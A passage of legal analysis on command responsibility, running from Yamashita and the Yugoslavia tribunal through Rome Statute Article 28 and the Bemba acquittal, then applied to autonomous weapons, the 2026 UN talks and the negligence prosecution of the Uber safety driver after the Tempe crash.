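In February 1946 the US Supreme Court refused, by six votes to two, to set Yamashita's conviction aside. Chief Justice Stone's majority held that the charge described a violation of the law of war, but did not weigh the evidence. It reasoned that a commander has an "affirmative duty" to take the measures within his power, and appropriate in the circumstances, to protect prisoners and civilians. Stone found this duty in the Hague and Geneva Conventions, one of which requires an armed force to have a commander "responsible for his subordinates". He also argued that the law could hardly protect civilians if the commander of an invading army were free to neglect them.

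Justice Murphy, dissenting, thought the word "responsible" had nothing to do with a commander's criminal guilt. Several authorities took it to mean answerable to a higher officer. He restated the charge as the victors telling Yamashita that they had done everything possible to destroy his control of his troops and now condemned him for losing it. Murphy did not oppose liability for commanders as such, and wrote that the problem would have been entirely different if there had been "some element of knowledge or direct connection with the atrocities".

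Justice Rutledge agreed with Murphy about the charge but was more concerned with the fairness of the trial. The prosecution had added 59 allegations on the day the trial began, and the commission admitted affidavits and hearsay. The army executed Yamashita on 23 February.

Critics have long said that Yamashita was executed without proof that he knew of the crimes. Landrum, in *The Yamashita War Crimes Trial*, writes that Yamashita could not have foreseen that a court would judge him by the strictest standard ever devised for a commander. The criticism is fair to the commission's findings but slightly overstates the lack of evidence. If the legal officer was telling the truth, Yamashita knew of at least one set of unlawful killings. His chief of staff also testified that Yamashita had received complaints about the military police and had their commander removed. That testimony was meant to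 help Yamashita, but it also suggests that some news of abuses reached him.

The commission that tried Yamashita never explained which witnesses it believed. Its verdict is therefore consistent with holding commanders liable only if they knew of the crimes, if they had warning signs, or if they failed in a duty to find out. The War Crimes Commission concluded in its report that crimes on this scale were evidence either that Yamashita knew or that he had failed in such a duty, and added that the law needed "further elucidation".

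Other post-war tribunals differed in how they treated a superior's failure to inquire. A Nuremberg tribunal cleared Field Marshal Erhard Milch of responsibility for lethal experiments on prisoners at Dachau because the evidence did not show that he knew what they involved. He had the authority to stop them, but the judges mentioned no duty to inquire. Another Nuremberg tribunal convicted Karl Brandt, who held high authority over Germany's medical services. He had heard a report on experiments in which three concentration camp prisoners died, and had not investigated.

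### From Protocol I to the Yugoslavia tribunal

States put the rule into a treaty, Additional Protocol I, in 1977. Article 87 obliges states to require commanders who are aware of coming or past breaches to prevent such breaches and, where appropriate, to start proceedings against the offenders. Article 86(2) makes superiors responsible if they knew, or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude", that a subordinate was committing or was going to commit a breach, and if they did not take all feasible measures to prevent or repress it.

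When the UN Security Council created the Yugoslavia tribunal, the ICTY, in 1993, it used slightly different words. Article 7(3) of the tribunal's statute covers a superior who "knew or had reason to know" that a subordinate was about to commit a crime or had already done so. The judges divided the rule into three elements:

1. The defendant was the superior of the people who committed the crime, and had effective control over them.
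2. The defendant knew or had reason to know of the crime.
3. The defendant failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it or to punish those who committed it.

### Effective control

The leading case on the first element concerns the Čelebići prison camp in central Bosnia, where guards killed and tortured Serb detainees in 1992. Zdravko Mucić ran the camp, but the prosecution had no document appointing him, and he argued that this left his authority unproven. The appeals judges of the ICTY (2001) disagreed because the test was effective control, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes, with or without a formal title. Mucić controlled the guards, sorted the detainees and could release them. His kindness to some detainees was also evidence against him, because it showed that he had the power to help.

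Influence is not enough, however. The prosecution also tried to convict Zejnil Delalić, a co-defendant, and argued that substantial influence over the camp should suffice. The judges found too little support for this in the practice of states, in a passage that the IRMCT's *Effective control v. substantial influence* reproduces. (The IRMCT is the court that took over the tribunal's remaining work.)

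A formal title also does not settle whether a commander had control. In Čelebići, the judges said that a court may presume control from formal authority until there is proof to the contrary. In its judgment on the Bosnian general Enver Hadžihasanović, the ICTY (2008) made clear that the prosecution must still prove control beyond reasonable doubt. Foreign volunteers formally attached to his corps had kidnapped civilians and beheaded one of them. The appeals judges reversed his conviction for these crimes because the volunteers had joined his troops in combat but largely acted independently. He could have imposed his will on them only by attacking them.

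A commander may have effective control even if their only power is to report crimes to the authorities, as long as reporting is likely to lead to action. Later judgments in a digest by the Case Matrix Network, a legal research service, also treat the ability to either prevent or punish crimes as sufficient. An officer who learns of a massacre only after it is over may therefore still have had effective control.

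### "Reason to know"

The prosecutors in Čelebići argued that a commander has reason to know of a crime if he lacks the relevant information only because he seriously neglected his duty to obtain it. The Manila commission may have applied the same rule.

The appeals judges refused because they thought this came close to convicting people for negligence or without fault. A commander who fails to keep informed, or never sets up a system for monitoring the troops, may deserve military discipline but is not necessarily a criminal. To be convicted, he must have had information that put him on notice and called for further inquiry. The judges did allow a court to presume knowledge if a commander had the means to find out and deliberately did not use them.

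They had to explain Yamashita's conviction, so they treated it as a case about notice, reasoning that atrocities over such a wide area for almost eleven months should have alerted him. They explained other post-war cases in the same way. One court had said that the industrialist Hermann Röchling had a duty to keep himself informed about deported workers, but it had also noted that he could not have missed the prisoners' uniforms when he inspected his plants.

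The appeals judges read Yamashita as clearer than it was. The Manila commission made no express finding that Yamashita was on notice, and the judges could say only that its statement "implied" one. They also claimed that the War Crimes Commission had reached the same conclusion, although the Commission had left the question open. But as a rule for future cases, their reading is closer to what Murphy had asked for.

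In March 2000 ICTY trial judges convicted Tihomir Blaškić, who commanded Bosnian Croat forces in central Bosnia, and held that a commander's ignorance is no defence if it results from negligence in his duties. In 2004 the appeals judges rejected that reading and followed Čelebići. They also endorsed a warning from the appeals judges of the Rwanda tribunal, the ICTY's sister court, that referring to "negligence" in this context leads to confusion.

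Information can put a commander on notice without identifying a particular crime. According to a judgment in the Case Matrix Network's digest, it must be "sufficiently alarming" to show a risk of similar crimes and to justify further inquiry. The Hadžihasanović appeal applied this test to a commander who knows that his soldiers have committed crimes and has not punished them. His knowledge and failure to punish do not in themselves prove that he knew they would commit more crimes, but depending on the circumstances they may be alarming enough to require him to inquire further.

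A general who reads that guards beat prisoners last month may well be on notice that they might do it again, while one whose staff send no reports may not be. The weakness of this rule is that a commander can be safer from liability if he receives less information, at least as long as nobody can prove that he arranged this.

### The subordinates and their crime

Command responsibility also requires that a subordinate has committed a crime. In the case of Naser Orić, who commanded Bosnian Muslim forces in Srebrenica, the ICTY had to decide how precisely the prosecution must prove this. In 1992 and 1993, Serb detainees in the town suffered severe beatings, and several died. In 2006 the trial judges sentenced Orić to two years for failing to prevent these crimes.

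The appeals judges acquitted Orić in 2008. The prosecution does not have to name every offender and may be able to identify them by their unit, but the trial judges had not properly established that any of his subordinates was guilty. They had identified one, an officer of the military police, but had made no finding that he was criminally responsible for what happened to the detainees. They had also not found that Orić knew or had reason to know of the officer's conduct. A superior cannot be guilty under command responsibility unless a subordinate is guilty, and no court has yet had to decide whether a machine could count as a subordinate.

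A commander's liability also depends on when the crime was committed. Amir Kubura, Hadžihasanović's co-defendant, took command of a brigade in April 1993, and the prosecution charged him with failing to punish crimes its soldiers had allegedly committed in January. In 2003 the appeals judges held, by three votes to two, that a commander is not liable for crimes committed before he took over. The majority found no support for such liability in state practice. It also relied on Protocol I, which refers to a subordinate who "was committing or was going to commit" a breach.

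The dissenters argued that a commander who discovers a past crime has the power to punish it and should have a duty to do so. Their argument is strong, because under the majority's rule, if a commander dies or leaves his post the day after a massacre, his successor can ignore it without committing this offence. The trial judges in Orić openly disagreed with the ruling but considered themselves bound by it. The appeals judges in that case left it in place, although several of them also had doubts.

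### Article 28 of the Rome Statute

The states that founded the ICC departed from the Yugoslavia tribunal's rule. Article 28 of the Rome Statute has one test for military commanders and people effectively acting as commanders, and another, harder for prosecutors to meet, for all other superiors.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What the superior must have known |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 86(2) | Superiors | Knew, or had information that should have led them to conclude that a breach was under way or coming |
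| ICTY statute, Article 7(3) | Military and civilian superiors | Knew, or had information alarming enough to call for inquiry |
| Rome Statute, Article 28(a) | Military commanders | Knew, or should have known in the circumstances |
| Rome Statute, Article 28(b) | Other superiors | Knew, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes |

The ICTY would probably have acquitted a general whose staff sent him no reports, unless he had deliberately avoided finding out. He might be guilty under Article 28(a), which covers commanders who "should have known" of the crimes. In 2009, pre-trial judges at the ICC read those words as a form of negligence and held that commanders have an active duty to inform themselves. A government minister in the same position would not be guilty under Article 28(b), because he could not have consciously disregarded reports he never received.

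For civilian superiors, the prosecution must also prove that the crimes concerned activities within their effective responsibility and control. The ICTY had no separate knowledge test for civilians. It limited their liability through the first element; according to a passage in the Case Matrix Network's digest, they must have had control similar to a military commander's. Dario Kordić, a powerful Bosnian Croat politician, did not meet that requirement, although the judges convicted him on other grounds.

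The "should have known" standard fits oddly with the rest of the Statute. Under Article 30, a soldier who attacks civilians is guilty only if he acts with intent and knowledge, but the general above him can be held responsible for the same crime through negligence. The general can therefore be much less at fault than the soldier, though the general is liable only if the soldier is guilty.

### Bemba's conviction and acquittal

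The ICC's main test of Article 28 was the trial of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician who led a rebel movement with its own army. In October 2002 he sent troops into the Central African Republic to help its president resist a coup. Before they withdrew in March 2003, many of them murdered and raped civilians and looted their property. Bemba mostly stayed in Congo.

Three trial judges unanimously convicted Bemba in March 2016, as de Beer recounts in *All Necessary and Reasonable Measures*. They found that he had effective control and actually knew of the crimes, so they did not have to rely on "should have known". The outcome depended on the third element. Bemba had set up inquiries, warned his troops in a speech, written to a UN representative and had a few soldiers tried for looting, but the judges thought these measures grossly inadequate and partly intended to protect the movement's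 reputation. They sentenced him to eighteen years.

The ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2018) reversed his conviction by three votes to two. The majority held that many of the criminal acts lay outside the charges. For the remaining acts, it found that the trial judges had made serious errors in assessing the measures he took to prevent or punish his troops' crimes. The judges had paid too little attention to the difficulty of investigating as a "remote commander" with troops in a foreign country, and they had been wrong to hold his motives against him.

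The majority's general statements matter more for later cases. Commanders do not have to take every conceivable measure, and they may weigh the drawbacks of each, including its effect on military operations. They may choose the least disruptive measure that can reasonably be expected to work. A trial court must also identify what the commander should concretely have done, because a defendant can hardly disprove a claim that he could always have done more. The Manila commission never told Yamashita which measures would have been enough.

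The passage on inquiries is more doubtful. *Commanders' duty and the administration of justice* (2018) quotes the majority's reasoning that a commander who sets up independent inquiries must leave them free to do their work, so a court cannot blame him "merely because of shortfalls in their execution". He would be at fault only if the shortfalls were serious and he knew of them and could correct them. This makes sense for inquiries that really are independent, but a commander who decides what an inquiry may look into bears some responsibility for what it misses. The trial judges had also criticised the mandates, and one of Bemba's commissions was limited to looting although there were also reports of rape.

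The judges also disagreed about how far an appeals court should defer to the trial court on the facts. According to the ICC's *Non-Authoritative Summary of Appeal Judgment* (2018), the majority required factual findings to be "clear and unassailable". The two dissenters would have confirmed the conviction, according to their joint opinion (ICC, 2018). Across the trial and the appeal, five of the eight judges thought Bemba guilty.

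The acquittal has made the third element harder to prove, especially against a distant commander who can show that he responded in some way. It probably does not protect a commander who did nothing. It also does not make a crisis an excuse. In the 2011 Bagosora appeal, quoted by the Case Matrix Network, the Rwanda tribunal's judges held that a superior must still act during a crisis, although what is reasonable depends on the control he actually has.

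### The subordinate's crime or the superior's neglect

The law has never quite settled whether command responsibility makes a commander guilty of his subordinates' crimes or of a separate offence of neglecting his duty. If soldiers murder prisoners, and their general should have known and did nothing, a court could convict him either of the war crime of murder or of the separate offence.

Both approaches were in use after the Second World War. France and China passed laws that treated certain superiors as accomplices in their subordinates' crimes. By contrast, an American commission on Guam tried Japanese officers in 1946 on a charge headed "Neglect of Duty", and sentenced one vice-admiral to life imprisonment for neglect alone.

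One paragraph of the Čelebići appeal judgment holds a superior who fails to use his control responsible "for the commission of the crimes", while another says he stands trial for his own failure to act. Later ICTY judgments leaned towards the second view. In 2003, the appeals judges in the Krnojelac case said that a superior is charged with failing in his duty, not with committing his subordinates' crimes.

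By contrast, Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes a commander responsible for crimes that his forces commit "as a result of" his failure to control them properly, and the trial judges convicted Bemba of murder, rape and pillage. This wording fits a failure to prevent crimes but is hard to apply to a failure to punish them, because nothing a commander does after a massacre can have caused it, though letting one massacre go unpunished may encourage the next.

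Whether a commander is guilty of neglect or of his troops' crime affects other parts of the doctrine. If the wrong is neglect, it makes sense to require only negligence, and it is hard to see why a new commander should be free to ignore a massacre his troops committed before he took over. If he is guilty of the massacre itself, it seems unfair to convict him because he should have known about it, and the rule that protects new commanders from liability for earlier crimes is easier to defend.

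Germany's code of international crimes avoids some of the difficulty by dividing the doctrine into several offences. A superior who knowingly lets a subordinate commit a war crime faces the same punishment as the subordinate. A superior who negligently fails to supervise commits a separate offence, with a maximum sentence of three years, if the crime was foreseeable and preventable.

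## Whether commanders answer for what an autonomous weapon does

Even Germany's lesser offence of negligent supervision requires a crime by a subordinate. In the minibus case, the munition selected the target, and the operator who launched it may not have committed a war crime. Some lawyers have therefore proposed that courts treat the weapon itself as the commander's subordinate.

### Whether a weapon can be a subordinate

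Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias argued in a 2020 article on autonomous cyber weapons that commanders answer for what these weapons do. According to Spadaro's *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (2023), they think control over such a weapon "resembles and replicates" a commander's control over soldiers. A commander can replace a weapon or withdraw it from the battlefield, change what it does, and confine it to a certain area, target or period.

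Scharf and Bazzy apply the idea to decision-support systems such as Lavender, which they call "digital subordinates". Under their proposal, developers, procurement officers and operators could count as the system's commanders, alongside the officers in the chain of command.

Spadaro's main reply is that commanders make these decisions about every weapon they have. An officer can move a howitzer, limit where it fires or send it back to the depot, but that doesn't make the howitzer a subordinate. In her view, control over a tool differs in kind from authority over a person, however well the tool works on its own.

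The wording of the treaties supports her. Additional Protocol I refers to members of the armed forces and "other persons under their control", and the Rome Statute refers to "forces" and "subordinates". In Bemba, the ICC's trial judges listed ten signs of effective control. A few would apply to a munition, such as the power to send forces into battle and withdraw them. But many make sense only if the subordinates are people, such as the commander's power to promote or discipline members of the force, or the fact that the commander represents the ideology they follow.

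Judges are also limited in how broadly they can read these words, because Article 22 of the Rome Statute forbids them to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. It is arguable whether that ban also covers forms of liability, but it gives courts some reason not to read "forces" as including a drone.

One of Spadaro's arguments goes too far, however. She reasons that effective control means the ability to prevent and punish crimes, that nobody can punish a machine, and that a commander therefore cannot have effective control over one. But Yugoslavia tribunal judgments treated the ability to do either as enough, and a commander can prevent a munition from attacking anyone by not using it. The better objection to applying the doctrine to machines is that it concerns authority over people. Commanders train soldiers on the assumption that they have common sense and a basic morality, and can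 threaten to punish those whom training does not restrain, but neither method works on a munition.

A further problem with Scharf and Bazzy's wider list of commanders is that it includes people who lack effective control over the weapon. A developer who sold the munition to the army a year ago cannot call it back, and neither can the official who signed the contract. The tribunal reversed Hadžihasanović's conviction for the foreign volunteers' crimes because he lacked effective control over them, even though they had fought alongside his troops. Calling everyone who contributed to a weapon its commander would abandon the effective control requirement, which limits command responsibility.

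The idea of a digital subordinate may appeal to people partly because they already see autonomous weapons as agents. In one study, staff at the Dutch Ministry of Defence attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a human-operated drone. A UN expert group warned in 2019 against describing autonomous weapons in human terms.

### The missing crime

Even if a court accepted the munition as a subordinate, the commander would have nothing to answer for unless the munition had committed a crime. Attacking civilians is a war crime only if the attacker has a certain state of mind. A munition has no state of mind, so there would be no guilty subordinate, as in the Orić case.

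Buchan and Tsagourias try to avoid this result by arguing that the subordinate need only carry out the conduct element, such as striking civilians. They distinguish justifications from excuses. A soldier who kills in self-defence has a justification, so the killing is lawful and the superior did nothing wrong by allowing it. A soldier with severely diminished mental capacity may have an excuse, but the killing remains unlawful. According to the legal scholar Chantal Meloni, a superior who failed to prevent it can still be liable. Buchan and Tsagourias infer that a superior can also be liable for an unlawful attack by a machine, even though the machine cannot be blamed.

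Spadaro answers that an excuse is exceptional, whereas a machine can never form a guilty mind. That is true, but the more basic difference is that an excused soldier usually meant to do what he did, while the munition has no intent at all. Someone who shoots prisoners during a psychotic episode may fully intend to kill them, so a court can find both the conduct and the intent before it considers the excuse. Even if a rule lets commanders be held responsible for what excused soldiers do, it does not follow that they are responsible for events that were never crimes.

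Command responsibility can instead rest on a human subordinate's crime. It works normally if an operator uses an autonomous weapon to commit a war crime and the operator's superior fails to prevent or punish it. The same is true of a programmer who deliberately builds a weapon to hit civilians, as long as the programmer has a superior with effective control and the prosecution can connect the programming to an armed conflict and to the attack.

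But this does not help in the cases that worry people most, where the weapon's autonomy prevents the operator from having the required state of mind. Spadaro points out that the operator's superior is then not responsible either. The officer who wrote the misleading summary would not normally be liable in their place, because a careless omission from a document is not a war crime.

The mismatch between Articles 28 and 30 of the Rome Statute makes this especially awkward. A commander who never asked about dusk could be convicted under Article 28's "should have known" standard, but only if an operator had committed a crime under the stricter standard of Article 30. In 2014, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, the ICC's appeals judges read Article 30 as requiring virtual certainty that the result will follow, so an operator's carelessness would not be enough.

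### What a commander can know

A commander is criminally responsible for a subordinate's crime only if the commander knew, or had reason to know, that the subordinate was committing or about to commit it. Test results show how often a munition fails, but a court would also need evidence of what the commander knew about the operators and how they meant to use the munition.

The summary's average also hid the danger, because the munition may have made no errors in daylight. Even the 10% is uncertain, since six errors in sixty trials are compatible with a true rate between about 5% and 20%.

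An overall error rate of 3% for a weapon that the army has approved is probably not "sufficiently alarming" to put a commander on notice. A table showing that every error happened at dusk probably would put the commander on notice, at least if the commander knew that operators were launching at dusk. A commander who never received the table would probably not be liable under the Yugoslavia tribunal's rule, but under a "should have known" standard, a court could ask whether a competent officer would have requested it.

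Spadaro thinks commanders should understand a system well enough to judge whether their troops can use it lawfully in the circumstances. No treaty explicitly requires this, but she finds it implicit in the duty under Additional Protocol I to take constant care to spare civilians. That seems right, although a commander who breaks this duty does not automatically commit an international crime.

Errors in the field can be more informative than the summary. If the munition's true error rate were 3%, the chance of two or more errors in the first five launches would be less than 1%, compared with about 8% if the rate were 10%. A commander who saw two errors in five launches would have good reason to doubt the summary and ask about the conditions. A single error in forty launches would be no reason to doubt the 3% figure.

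According to Spadaro, the first malfunction may not be a war crime by the operator, but it puts both operator and superior on notice. If the same fault is likely to recur, the superior may have to withdraw the system until engineers have corrected it. This reasoning works well where recklessness is enough for liability, because an operator who launches again after a warning may be knowingly taking an unjustified risk. It works much less well under Article 30, because an operator who has seen one or two failures is still far from virtually certain that the next launch will hit civilians. The superior may therefore have notice that the system is dangerous, but not that a crime will be committed.

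Some systems also act too quickly for a commander to learn anything useful during an attack. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of a session on autonomous weapons that year, Singapore's delegate cited air defence, where an incoming threat may leave only seconds to respond, and doubted that a person could intervene meaningfully in that time. Israel's delegate likewise argued that people can exercise judgment through design, planning and activation without supervising the whole operation.

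If they are right, a court must look mainly at what the commander knew before authorising the weapon. This does not necessarily help the defence, because a commander who knows that nobody will be able to stop the weapon has more reason to find out beforehand how it might fail.

### What a commander can still do

Most measures available to a commander come before the launch. International courts have expected commanders to train their troops in the law of war, obtain reports on operations, order an end to unlawful practices, and plan operations to make crimes less likely. Spadaro adapts these measures to autonomous weapons. Operators should learn how a system works, how it can malfunction and how to deactivate it. The commander can choose the level of automation for a mission and limit where and how long the weapon operates.

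In the minibus case, an order not to launch at dusk would have prevented the strike. The order would have had little downside if the attack could wait until morning. After the Bemba appeal, a prosecutor has to name a concrete measure of this kind, and a ban on dusk launches is much easier to defend in court than a total ban on the munition.

Punishment is harder to adapt to a weapon. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that reprogramming or deactivating it can serve the purposes of punishment, but Spadaro doubts that this achieves retribution, deterrence or rehabilitation. Either step does prevent further harm, so a court could reasonably treat it as a preventive measure. The commander can still investigate the operator, and must submit the matter to the authorities if there are grounds to suspect a crime. A commander who withdrew the munition but ignored evidence that the operator knew of the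 10% would not fulfil that duty.

### The commander in the minibus case

The commander's liability depends on what both the commander and the operator knew. The table covers a single launch at dusk, where the commander has effective control over the operator and there is no good reason to take a 10% risk.

| Who knew of the 10% before the launch | Where recklessness is enough for the war crime | Where Article 30 applies |
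|---|---|---|
| Neither | The operator probably committed no crime, so the commander is not liable | Not liable |
| Only the operator | The operator may be guilty; the commander is liable only if something else gave warning, or if the commander later learned of the crime and did nothing | Not liable |
| Only the commander | The operator is probably innocent, so command responsibility fails, but a direct charge against the commander is possible | Neither charge is likely to succeed |
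| Both | The operator may be guilty, and so may a commander who knew of the planned launch and failed to stop it | Not liable |

On the original facts, the commander had seen only the 3% figure. If the operator had seen no more than that, a claim of command responsibility fails. If the operator had read the engineer's report, the prosecution would still have to show that the commander had reason to suspect a reckless launch, and the summary alone gave the commander little reason to suspect one.

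Perhaps the most uncomfortable case is one in which only the commander knew of the danger at dusk. A commander who keeps it from the operator is more to blame than one who shares it, yet command responsibility does not apply because the operator committed no crime. The prosecution would have to charge the commander directly with ordering or launching the attack through an unwitting operator. That charge is available because the commander did more than fail to supervise.

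A commander who was not criminally liable at the time of the strike might become liable afterward. Suppose the commander orders an inquiry and discovers that the operator had read the report and launched anyway. If the launch was a crime, the commander must now act on it, and doing nothing could bring liability for failing to punish.

A court may also find that the commander failed to take feasible precautions when choosing the weapon. Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take them. But Spadaro notes that a breach is not in itself an international crime, although the state may owe reparation for it.

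### Proposals to change the law

Several writers would change the doctrine to cover this commander. Neha Jain, in a 2016 book chapter, and Peter Margulies, in a 2017 chapter, proposed new versions of command responsibility that cover harm done by machines. Margulies asks commanders for "dynamic diligence", continually reassessing a weapon and adjusting its limits. States could make such a change by amending the Rome Statute or agreeing on a new treaty. They could also change their army manuals and military penal codes, and hope that customary law follows.

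Spadaro doubts that any of this is necessary or useful. She argues that if command responsibility no longer required a crime by a human subordinate, it would become a negligence offence for anyone "in putative control" of a weapon. This would violate the principle of no punishment without fault. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof similarly thinks it unjust to convict commanders for actions of a weapon that they can neither predict nor punish.

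Their objections are strongest where the weapon does something nobody could have expected. They are weaker in the minibus case, because engineers had measured the error that killed the passengers. A commander who negligently ignores test results is still at fault, and under Article 28 negligence can already be enough to hold a commander responsible. The main difficulty is what to call the crime, because convicting the commander of attacking civilians would be misleading if nobody intended to attack them and the commander's only failing was not asking for the test results.

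In a 2021 article, James Kraska offers a way to avoid that problem by defending a wider idea of command accountability, which includes administrative and other non-judicial measures as well as criminal responsibility. The army could reprimand the minibus commander or remove them from command without proving a war crime. This fits how armies already work and could be quick. But the army would largely be judging itself, and the victims' families might reasonably feel that a lost promotion is an inadequate penalty for nine deaths.

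A separate offence of negligent supervision looks more promising. The idea goes back at least to the Guam trial of 1946. Germany's modern version applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, so legislators would have to require proof of the harm instead. They could make it an offence for a commander to grossly breach a defined duty to supervise an autonomous weapon, if the breach leads to civilian deaths. The duty might include obtaining test results for the expected conditions, using the weapon only in those conditions and withdrawing it after unexplained errors.

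An offence of this kind would describe the commander's fault accurately and carry a lower sentence than a war crime. It would also answer much of Spadaro's objection, since her main worry is that superiors will be blamed for more than they did. Causation would still be hard to prove, because the commander might have gone ahead even after seeing the 10% figure. The ICC could not try the offence without an amendment to its Statute, and national parliaments may hesitate to expose their own officers to prosecution.

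Spadaro would rather keep a human in enough control of the weapon to be directly responsible, so that the superior can then be held liable in the usual way. This is a sensible rule for designing and using weapons, but it gives a court no guidance when an army has failed to follow it.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed for more than ten years, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whether armies must keep people in control of autonomous weapons, and in what sense. The treaty has separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. Its members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision.

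Accountability has caused less open disagreement in these talks than whether to make rules binding. In its December draft, the *Rolling text* (2025), the treaty's expert group (the GGE on LAWS) provisionally agreed that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". The draft would require states to ensure individual accountability, including by using the weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control", and to set up internal procedures for investigating incidents. States "should" also give personnel understandable interfaces, guidance and training. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign Stop Killer Robots welcomed the sentence about machines but added that accountability is meaningful only if people have meaningful control.

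None of these provisions defines a crime or settles what a commander must have known. They do not exclude the theory of "digital subordinates", since it also aims to convict people. The draft's provisions on testing could matter more in court. They would have states test weapons in realistic simulations and ensure that the people in the chain of command understand the weapons' limitations in different circumstances. If an army made this a rule, a commander who had never asked about dusk could hardly claim that they were not expected to ask.

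The rule can only have that effect if it is binding, however, and states disagreed about this in 2026. Canada's delegate did not regard the listed control measures as existing obligations or accept that all of them had to be met together. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) insisted that all of them were required, even if the details varied. Panama's delegate argued that control was necessary for determining who is legally responsible when a weapon's operation leads to a war crime.

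The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also asked states to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to civilian use before the strike. The restriction would help protect that bus, but it would do less for the hypothetical minibus, which the munition mistook for a military vehicle.

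The expert group's final report, adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". The international lawyer Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this could cover a loose network in which one sensor finds a target, another system confirms it and a third attacks. The combination might change from one attack to the next, and different officers may be in charge of different parts, which could make it harder to establish which commander had authority over the people involved.

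The consensus was also weaker than it appeared. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate was ready to join it on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticised the report for not fully reflecting the progress states had made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

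The next step was the treaty's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. A majority of participating governments wanted new rules, and Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia said existing law already covered the technology.

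*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened on the last night. At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

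On 21 November the conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument. States will decide only at the end whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold, a critic of the outcome, thinks that states serious about such rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere. His view has merit because Russia and the United States can still block a binding protocol in 2028.

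A binding protocol could include a criminal clause. The CCW's amended protocol on mines, adopted in 1996, already requires states to punish people who violate it and wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians. But a clause that copied the word "wilfully" would not cover a careless commander, even one who had broken every rule on testing and training.

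## Charging the human who supervises the machine

Outside war, carelessness is often enough for a serious conviction, so negligence is the obvious charge against someone whose task is to watch an autonomous system and step in when it fails. The best-known prosecutions are of the operator of an Uber test vehicle in Arizona, a Tesla driver in California, and several drunk drivers in China who let software drive their cars.

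### Negligence and endangerment

To convict a supervisor of a negligent killing, a prosecutor has to show that the supervisor had a duty to intervene, that their inattention was a gross departure from reasonable care, and that an attentive person would have prevented the death. The duty is seldom disputed, because a person assumes it by taking the job or sitting in the driver's seat.

Reasonable care is harder to define. A system that drives well for hours gives its supervisor almost nothing to do, and people in that position tend to stop paying attention, which safety researchers call automation complacency. If most careful people would stop paying attention too, a brief lapse is hardly a gross departure from what a reasonable person would do. The prosecution has a better case if the supervisor chose to do something else, such as watch a video.

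Causation depends mostly on whether the supervisor had time to prevent the crash. If the danger became visible only half a second before impact, even a perfectly attentive supervisor could not have done so.

Endangerment offences punish someone for creating a risk, so the prosecution does not have to prove that the defendant caused a death. In Arizona, negligent homicide requires a death and a gross failure to perceive a substantial risk. Endangerment is a lesser charge and requires no injury, but the prosecution must prove more about the defendant's state of mind, because the defendant must have been reckless and therefore aware of the risk.

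### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, Uber's safety driver, sat behind the wheel. Her job was to monitor the road and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and an inward-facing camera. The table is based on the board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

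| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Looking down |
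| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, and begins a one-second delay before any emergency braking | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when Vasquez turns the wheel | Steers left |

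The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Its sensors had worked, but Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from crosswalks. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software did not alert the driver when the delay began. If the braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent a crash, the software would not brake hard to soften the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its emergency braking active. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph in the other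 three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

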